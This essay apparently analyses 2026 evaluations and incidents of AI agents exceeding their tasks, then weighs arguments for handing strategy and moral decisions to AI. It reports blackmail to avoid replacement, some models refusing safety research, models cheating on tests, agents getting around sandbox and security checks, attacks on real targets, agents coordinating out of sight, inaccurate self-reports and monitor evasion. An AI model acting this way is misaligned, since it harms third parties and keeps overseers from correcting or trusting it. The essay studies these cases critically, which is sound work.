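The access log would look the same whether the agent misread its instructions or overreached. To tell which happened, investigators have to examine the agent's instructions and written reasoning, and see whether the behavior stops when the instructions are made clearer. A single case can also start as a misreading and turn into overreach once the agent meets a barrier.

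Clearer instructions should make agents less likely to misread their tasks, while reducing overreach requires limiting what agents can access and training them better. The argument that a narrow task removes an AI's motive for seeking power applies only to self-interested motives.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

The best-known test of self-interest is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* (beSpacific reproduces the company's summary under the same title). The researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. Each model had a harmless business goal. In some versions the company was about to replace the model with an updated one, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal.

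The scenario grew out of an earlier test of Claude Opus 4, described in Anthropic's safety report on the model and quoted in Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude read emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The Daily Pac's *Do AI Models Act Like Insider Threats?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate in the later study was 96%, falling to 84% when the researchers removed the model's human-like name. Models from every developer sometimes did something harmful when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

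Blackmail to avoid replacement is self-interest by the definition above. The versions with a conflict over goals are harder to classify because people had assigned the goal. But the model was protecting that goal against the company that had set it, and keeping one's goals unchanged is one of the instrumental goals that worry safety researchers. A routine office role did not prevent the behavior in either version. The role did give the model access to the company's email, though, and without it the model would not have known about the replacement or the affair.

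Critics consider such scenarios contrived. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, told Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the researchers had closed off other options until the harmful one was the best available, though the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had prominently presented the work as a stress test, not as normal use. The 96% is the rate at which one model chose blackmail in a situation designed to make blackmail attractive, and it gives almost no information about how often an office agent would end up in such a situation. Anthropic's post, excerpted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), said the company knew of no real-world instances at the time.

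In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) later gave four leading models more ordinary work as coding assistants inside an AI company. They looked for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no instances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety-related research tasks, citing, among other reasons, concern about involvement in their own training. Open refusals are inconvenient, but people can still give the work to someone else. This study isn't directly comparable to the earlier one because it did not force the models to choose between harm and replacement.

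### Shortcuts in routine tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where Souly and Kirk work, tests advanced models and has also looked for more mundane departures from assigned tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes security tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. Every task has a defined scope and rules, and nobody prompted the models to break the rules. These tasks are clearly operational, since the goal is narrow and a program can check the answer at once.

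All five models tested by Britain's AISI tried forbidden shortcuts in some runs, often ones such as looking up solutions online or attacking systems that weren't the target. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so those rates come to about 67 and 37 runs. The true numbers may be higher because AISI's automated monitor can miss attempts.

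In some of these cases, the model probably misread the rules. When AISI later asked the models about their shortcuts, they described the shortcuts as wrong less than half the time, and AISI acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases the model clearly overreached, because it considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took the action anyway.

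Cheating did not consistently increase or decrease with model capability. AISI concludes that training methods substantially shape the behavior, which means developers may be able to reduce it. But even if the rate of cheating stays constant, more capable models can do more damage when they break the rules.

### A model that kept trying

The clearest case from a company's everyday work comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI had given some staff access to a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new model often kept looking for a way out.

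In one task, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat system. The contest's instructions were to submit results to a public website, and the model followed those instead. It may have misread which instruction took priority, but it overreached when the sandbox blocked the submission and it spent an hour finding a way around the block. Publishing a result looks like an operational step, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company quickly closed the submission, other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries built on it.

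In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A security check stopped it, and the model stated explicitly in its comments and reasoning that its next steps were meant to get around that check. Nothing suggested that it overreached because it was confused about the rule.

OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it with better monitoring. It reports no serious evasion of safeguards over the next several weeks, though it gives no rates for before or after the change. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped. An agent can therefore understand a limit at the start of a run and break it later because it has lost track of it. Longer tasks give agents more time to forget a limit and more chances to get past one.

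### Attacks on real targets

In late July, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are rough because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

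In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but concluded that several cases came close to causing it, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without leaving the intended scope, and nobody had told the agents to avoid real people. Misunderstanding played a large part in these runs. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, and in the most serious case, when someone challenged the agent, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. That is hard to explain as a misunderstanding and suggests overreach.

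In a much larger incident earlier that month, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that tests skill at exploiting software flaws, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. At its height, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part, though the agents that had found the board were a small minority of those launched.

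OpenAI had mistakenly assigned impossible tasks to many of the agents on the board. These agents still tried to get a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents identified the attack as out of scope and unethical, so misreading can't be the main explanation.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the others cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that they did this because they believed the shared research would be useful and were generally inclined to help peers. This isn't a clear case of overreach, but an agent that gives up its own task to help other agents has taken on an aim that nobody assigned. By the definition used here, that is a mild form of self-interest, even though the agents weren't trying to survive. Someone who designed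 a task restriction around the motives of a single system would not anticipate it.

The incident also gives reason to doubt that an agent with a limited goal will use only limited methods. Passing one test is a very limited goal, yet agents pursued it by gathering access, tools and allies over several days.

### Conflicting evidence on Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, but AISI's simulations suggest the opposite. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a *supply-chain attack*, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The software was simulated and was outside the assigned test.

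| Test | Limit exceeded | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: difficult security tasks in a simulation | Completed an attack on software outside the assignment | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: office work interrupted by a warning or denied access | Looked for another way to do what the warning had ruled out | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: office work after a second model rejected an action | Tried to get around the rejection | 5% | 0% |
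| OpenAI: the hardest security tasks, with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby | Mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: adversarial workplace tasks, no rules on when to ask | Caused an unauthorized or harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI: the same kind of tasks, with rules on when to ask | Caused an unauthorized or harmful outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Part of the disagreement may come from what AISI counted. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it begins. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general. The settings also differed. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that AISI chose challenges on which earlier attempts had failed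 and made internet access look like an accidental opening. OpenAI's tests mostly used explicit barriers or a planted target. Astra's training had penalized cheating in other tasks, and the effect of that training may have carried over better to OpenAI's tests than to AISI's. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in one of its tests doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

AISI's test also had a broken approval step. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Misreading may explain some of those runs, and the testers had invited it. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps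 GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it. Those cases are overreach rather than misreading. Companies whose staff have switched on automatic approval give their agents much the same reply that Astra received when it asked for permission.

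The last two rows of the table give a rough idea of how much misreading contributes to bad outcomes. Telling Sol, the older model, when it had to stop and ask removed 57% of its bad outcomes and cut its rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The same rules removed only about 12% of Astra's bad outcomes. Better instructions would therefore have helped Sol a great deal, but most of Astra's remaining failures had some other cause. The rules both clarified what the models could do and told them to pause, so the figures don't isolate the effect of misreading.

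OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on its employees' coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol, and OpenAI describes such misbehavior as very rare overall. When it did misbehave, Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI attributes misbehavior in coding to eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed.

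The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in this respect. On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model went beyond what it was authorized to do without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of its actions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying in scope. Neither report gives rates for these behaviors. Going ahead without permission looks like overreach, but the inaccurate accounts are harder to classify, since an agent might misreport its work to get credit, to avoid interruption or by mistake.

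### What faulty tests and missing safeguards do to the evidence

An agent has a much stronger incentive to overreach when its task is impossible. If honest work brings no reward, any detour that might succeed within the system's horizon is better than continuing. A company therefore can't use the Hugging Face figures to estimate how often its agents would misbehave on tasks they can complete. But companies also assign impossible tasks by accident. For example, someone at the booking company could easily ask for a report that requires data the agent has no permission to read.

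In AISI's July runs and its Astra simulations, the testers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. OpenAI's production safeguards were also off during the Hugging Face incident. Based on later testing, the company thinks they would have prevented it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If OpenAI is right, customers face a much lower risk than the incident suggests. But a filter that stops an attack doesn't change why the agent attempted it, and AI companies' own staff may work with models that lack some of these filters. Willison found AISI's July incident "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. AISI's specialists chose those conditions and did not expect the result, so a less experienced company could make the same mistake.

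A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. AISI can't be sure when its agents in July understood that their targets were real. If an agent attacked a real organization while believing it was fictional, it misread its situation, even if the transcript looks alarming. Help Net Security reports that in September AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results.

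The 2026 cases show no clear self-preservation, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence because few of the agents faced a threat of replacement. Investigators also rely heavily on agents' written reasoning to infer their motives, and AISI found that models often broke the rules without writing anything about it. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to try. If that trend continues, it will become harder to tell overreach from self-interest.

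Agents are also becoming faster at gaining control of computer systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test in which AISI had models try to take over part of a well-defended simulated company network. Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The takeover was the assigned task, so it doesn't count as going beyond it. A fault in the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and no human defenders were watching. Even so, the typical takeover time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If both models had been trained to look no more than a day ahead, a typical takeover would have been beyond the older model's horizon but well within the newer one's.

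## What it costs to keep AI out of strategy, and the case for handing it over

A company that reserves strategy for people gives up whatever an AI strategist would have done better. Barak and Edelman expect that loss to be small because they think intelligence helps less with longer-term decisions. Other writers expect it to grow too large for any company or country to accept. Some of them want a *handover*, in which people deliberately give AI systems strategic and meta-level decisions.

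### Diminishing returns to foresight

Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build an AI system that plans years ahead. But they doubt that such systems will outperform everything else by so much that only AI with long-term goals is powerful in several key fields. They think people could lose control to AI only if that happened, because people will have short-range AI to help them.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one by a wide margin over the next few days. Further out, both do little better than the seasonal average, and more computing power hardly helps. They expect the same pattern for companies and countries, whose futures depend on many unpredictable people.

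Suppose, for illustration, that a small error in a forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a hundredfold. The forecast is then useful for about 13 days. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting measurements adds only a little under seven days.

Diminishing returns don't rule out a decisive advantage, because the value of those extra days depends on the field. If errors in a business forecast double every three months, a tenfold improvement extends the forecast by ten months. A booking company that foresees a change in hospital budgets ten months before its rivals could gain a great deal.

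Forecasting tournaments, in which people and AI systems give probabilities for the same events, can test the claim. If Barak and Edelman are right, the best forecasters should beat a simple rule of thumb by less when predicting five years ahead than when predicting one year ahead. But organizers need questions that resolve soon enough to score, so tournaments provide the least evidence about the long horizons that matter most for strategy.

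Strategy also involves more than prediction. A sailor can't say what the wind will do in an hour, but reaches port by adjusting the sails. An AI strategist could likewise respond well to each surprise, and small gains would compound. A firm that gains 1% on its rival every month is 3.3 times as large after ten years if the two started equal. Barak and Edelman could answer that people with short-range AI would make the same monthly gains, which is a good answer as long as waiting for people doesn't slow the AI down.

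One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI strategist needs only one long plan that works, so they have to show that no such plan exists. The objection is fair, because long-range planning can have a low average return even if a rare plan succeeds spectacularly.

Barak and Edelman also argue that checking an answer is easier than finding it, so an AI system could explain a plan to people who would never have thought of it. Undergraduates, for example, learn quantum mechanics, which took physicists centuries to discover. But the booking company can't run an experiment to settle whether to pursue hospitals, as physicists can to test quantum mechanics.

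### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman support their claim with research by Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men's army entrance tests. Some of the figures are below.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
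| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors and economists score higher on cognitive tests than politicians and chief executives, though they make shorter-term decisions and most earn less. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

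Chief executives' scores rise from 0.4 to 0.85 as companies get larger, and earnings nearly triple. On Barak and Edelman's account, the scores should fall or level off, because running a large company involves more people and probably longer plans.

Intelligence could also be important even though the scores are modest. Suppose success as a leader depends equally on 16 unrelated qualities, and companies choose the best person in every thousand overall. Those chosen would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each quality, almost exactly the score of the large-company chief executives. Greater intelligence would help any of them, but an AI system would also need the other 15 qualities.

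The table partly reflects how people enter each occupation. Medical schools select for academic ability, while voters and company boards look for other things. Barak and Edelman doubt that companies should hire smarter chief executives, because firms that pay them so much have a strong incentive to choose well. That is reasonable, but the data cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

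### When people become the bottleneck

Holden Karnofsky once proposed that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. In 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools would lose to agents, which act on their own.

Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If people's part takes a share *h* of the original time and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, then

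overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, the system can never run more than twice as fast, however good the software becomes. Replacing the overseer with an AI may then be worthwhile even if the AI is worse in other respects.

In an invented example, a company does 50 weeks of work between strategic decisions, then stops while its leaders deliberate for two weeks.

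| How much AI speeds up the work | Time per cycle if people still deliberate | Overall speed-up | Speed-up if AI also makes the decision at the new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time (no change) | 52 weeks | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 7 weeks | 7.4 | 10 |
| 100 times | 2.5 weeks | 21 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 2.05 weeks | 25 | 1,000 |

If AI speeds up all other work tenfold, a company that keeps strategy for people loses about a quarter of its possible speed. At a hundredfold, it loses almost four fifths. The loss is smaller if agents can keep working while the leaders think, as they usually can in a software company. Reserving strategy therefore slows the company greatly only if AI speeds up other work enormously. Requiring people to approve code becomes a serious slowdown much sooner, because they have to do it every day.

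Chess shows how a person's contribution can go from helping to hurting. In "advanced chess", each side is a person working with a program. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Players then began leaving most of the play to programs and choosing among their suggestions. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that nobody seems to have held a major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, a very strong program from Google DeepMind. But chess has fixed rules and players can see the whole board, so it is the kind of setting where they would expect AI to dominate.

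Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose what data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always restrict itself to giving advice.

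This proof assumes that the agent uses its freedom to benefit the user. An agent with a different aim could serve the user worse than a tool would, because it has more options. The proof supports a claim about the best performance agents can reach, but it gives no reason to think a handover would be safe.

Gwern expected companies to prefer AI agents to AI that only advises, unless the agents were considerably worse, though he thought laws and fear of rare disasters might slow the change. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that developers are now building agents because customers want them and it makes business sense. But Barak and Edelman would let short-range AI act as well as advise, for example by driving cars or trading shares. Gwern's argument is therefore strong against requiring people to approve every operational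 step, but much weaker against reserving a few long-range decisions for them.

### AI managers in real shops

Businesses run by AI offer some evidence about how well current systems manage. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

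For the second phase, the researchers used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. They also added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

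Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Anthropic suspects that the business improved in spite of its manager, Cash. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer helped more than Cash did. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

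These results fit Barak and Edelman's view that AI is more useful for work that can be checked than for leadership. The comparison is rough because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the trial, and no human manager ran a similar shop. Many customers were also trying to trick the agent.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes its co-founder Lukas Petersson as doubting that people could run the vending business much better than AI now does. Petersson admits that shops and cafés are harder, since they involve staff, contractors and regulators. AI also has trouble doing many things at once. When about 25 Fortune journalists gave an agent orders for a conference, it lost track of several, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before.

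Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and two employees to manage. People had therefore made the largest commitment, $270,000 in rent, before Luna started. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Luna had forgotten its own policy and someone had to remind it.

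Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the company's café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in. Many cafés with human managers fail too, so this doesn't prove that a person would have done better.

None of these businesses has run long enough to test a strategy over several years. The trials suggest that in 2026 AI was still a poor general manager, but the vending agent went from losing money to satisfying its makers in about a year. Petersson guesses that AI could replace people entirely in two years at a company like Walmart and in five years in health care. He has a stake in that forecast, and his own café does little to support the two-year estimate.

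### AI leaders in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested a different kind of strategic ability by having AI models lead rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn had three phases:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent.
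2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which didn't have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident. Only the model whose choice was replaced was told.

Payne found that the models played with considerable skill. They reasoned about what their opponents believed, and some signaled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Claude won 67% of its games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini 33%. Claude won every game without a deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75% when there was a deadline. These samples are tiny, since Claude's perfect record covers six games and GPT-5.2's 75% covers eight.

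These win rates come from models playing one another, so they can't show whether AI is a better strategist than a person. They also have little to do with safety, since a model that wins by escalating has shown a skill that a country should not want in a leader. In these games, no model ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and a few games reached strategic nuclear attack.

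One model seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A government that had tested it only without time limits would have thought it cautious. The models had only the information in the simulation, and they might behave differently in a real crisis. But Payne also cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

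Outside a simulation, even an AI's skill at strategy is hard to measure. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) compares AI advice on going to war with encryption. If encryption fails, the enemy reads the messages and acts on them, so its users can discover the failure. But if a government launches a preemptive strike because AI interpreted troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can find out what would have happened without the strike. An AI adviser might therefore never build a track record that justifies trusting it with such decisions.

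### Handing over in a hurry

Some people support handing strategy to AI because they think humans will run out of time, not because they think AI is ready for it. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that as AI improves, not deferring to it becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible". He defines full deference as having AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions.

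Greenblatt sets demanding conditions:

- The systems must not be scheming, which means secretly working against people. He treats this as a separate problem, although he considers it a large part of the difficulty.
- They must do good work even where people can't check it and feedback is poor, as with strategy.
- They should be only slightly more capable than the task requires. He thinks systems about as able as top human experts would be enough, partly because they might work more than 30 times as fast.
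- They must accept correction from some group of people, who would keep long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

If the first systems meet these conditions, Greenblatt hopes they will make their successors even more trustworthy. If they had a lead of perhaps a month over other dangers, he puts the chance that they would manage the risks successfully at more than 90%, though he adds a question mark to the figure. He writes that deferring to AI in a rush would be extremely risky and that buying more time would be much better. He thinks deferring in a rush is probably the best option if people can't buy time, but he doesn't argue for that in the essay.

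He also allows for partial deference. If AI systems were trustworthy in everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems were ready. This is close to a temporary task restriction.

Suppose a responsible AI company has a three-month lead over a reckless rival, and making very powerful AI safe would take 25 to 125 years of research at today's pace, or 100 to 500 times that lead. Supporters of an early handover suggest that AI researchers might think 50 times as fast as people, gain another factor of 10 to 20 by growing from 1,000 researchers to 100,000, and a factor of 3 by working around the clock. If people had to understand and check the work, the speed-up might be only tenfold.

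| How the company works | Speed-up | Research completed in three months |
|---|---|---|
| People check the work | 10 | 2.5 years |
| AI works unchecked, lower estimate | 50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500 | 375 years |
| AI works unchecked, higher estimate | 50 × 20 × 3 = 3,000 | 750 years |
| AI works unchecked, but 2% of the work can't go any faster (lower estimate for the rest) | about 48 | 12 years |

On these assumptions, the company completes far less than 25 years of research if humans check the work, and more than 125 years if it hands over to AI. The gap follows from Amdahl's law, under which the company could work 100 times as fast only if human checking stayed below 1% of the original work.

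The last row shows how fragile the conclusion is. If just 2% of the research is experiments that take as long as before, the company misses its deadline even if it gives up all checking. Real speed-ups also seem much smaller than the separate factors suggest. For example, Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains far larger than the measured speed-up in its models' progress.

A company that hands over to scheming systems after one month also loses the chance that something else might have averted disaster in the next five months, such as technical trouble at the rival or government intervention. The calculation treats an early disaster as no worse than a late one, which makes a hasty handover look better than it is.

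A deeper problem with Greenblatt's conditions is that people have to judge whether an AI system reasons well about questions they can't answer reliably themselves. If they train it by rewarding arguments they find convincing, it may learn to make convincing arguments rather than correct ones.

Some researchers hope to get around this by extending trust gradually. A system that people trust with three months of work would build and check one that can do six months of work, and so on, reaching 64 years after eight doublings. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving the system's aims, the chance that they survive all eight is 92%. At 95% per step, it is 66%. The systems might correct some of each other's errors, but only if the first one is sound, and people would have to establish that themselves.

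### Handing over moral decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for a much larger handover, and not only because time may be short. The essay is a personal guest post written during a visit to the research organization Forethought, and doesn't state the organization's position. It argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. It also argues that these systems should revise their values through moral reflection so that they don't preserve today's mistakes.

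Much of the argument depends on how much value is at stake. Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the best one, AI finds the correct moral values and acts on them. In the second, AI follows a compromise among reasonable moral theories. In the third, people stay in charge and nobody aims at any particular set of values. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise has less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that human control has less than 10% of the value of the compromise. By those guesses, keeping people in charge would lose more than 99% of the best future's value. But philosophers deeply disagree about the underlying questions, so the figures are weak evidence.

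The essay sets six conditions for a handover:

- There is strong evidence that the systems have no hidden motives.
- They are good at philosophy and willing to change their minds.
- They don't try to make their current values permanent.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions people give them, and vastly superior to people before they receive most decisions.
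- They have already made good decisions where less is at stake, for example in running a company.

Current systems don't meet these conditions. Bentham's Bulldog says Claude is not coherent enough to be president, and the café in Stockholm would not pass the last test.

Two of the conditions are also in tension. People are supposed to confirm that a system's motives are good, but the system is supposed to change its values afterwards, so a test passed in one year gives less assurance about the values it will hold ten years later. Requiring that values change only for good reasons helps, but eventually only the AI systems would be able to judge whether the reasons were good.

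A more basic objection is that people have a claim to govern themselves even if someone else would govern better. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them, that the future may contain vast numbers of digital minds who also deserve a say, and that people could keep control of the resources near Earth while AI governed distant space. The last point is a real concession, but Bentham's Bulldog also says that a handover would eventually require giving AI control over the legal system. People who later regretted the handover would then have no lawful way to reverse it.

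Greenblatt would let AI decide how to get through a dangerous period while people keep the final say on values, whereas Bentham's Bulldog would let AI decide on values as well. An AI system could be good enough at strategy for Greenblatt's purpose without having any claim to decide what people should want.

### Whether rivals can keep a restriction together

The argument from competition is much weaker if all rivals accept the same restriction. A company gives up little by deliberating for two weeks if its competitors have to do the same. But each company may gain by secretly breaking the rule.

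Suppose two rivals follow a rule that only people decide strategy. Each gains 3 points a year while both keep the rule, and 1 point a year if both give strategy to AI. A rival that breaks the rule alone gains 5 points a year until the other notices and follows. If detection takes *d* years and the rivalry lasts *T* years, keeping the rule earns 3T points and breaking it earns 5d + (T − d), so keeping it is better whenever T is greater than 2d. If detection takes one year, the rule holds as long as the rivalry will last more than two years. It fails if breaking the rule for one year gives a permanent lead, which is what people fear from very capable AI.

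Violations would be hard to detect because an inspector can confirm that a person signed a decision, but not that the person did more than accept what AI recommended. A rival could therefore keep all its formal approvals while giving AI real authority over strategy. Gwern described early signs of this in the US drone program, where a shortage of pilots threatened to turn human control into a formality. Schulman expected similar pressure against his proposal to require that people understand what they approve.

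Rivals have reached at least one agreement of this kind. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and publicly affirmed the need for people to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

It is a political statement rather than a treaty, has no inspections or penalties, and doesn't define human control. A president with six minutes to act on an AI system's warning and recommended response still makes the decision, so the statement would allow the kind of advice that worries Müller and colleagues. Payne's results suggest such advice could favor escalation.

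The Lima statement is weak evidence that rivals would accept a broader restriction on AI, because its promise is unusually easy to keep. Leaders already have strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, and in peacetime they lose little by taking a few minutes for human judgment. Keeping AI out of commercial strategy or weapons research could mean falling further behind every month.

Rivals are more likely to follow rules about what AI systems can do directly. Inspectors with access to a system could check whether it can launch a missile, move money or change its own permissions without a person's action. Companies in one country could also face the same law and inspectors, which would remove much of the advantage of cheating. Neither measure would reveal how much a chief executive or a general relies on an AI adviser.
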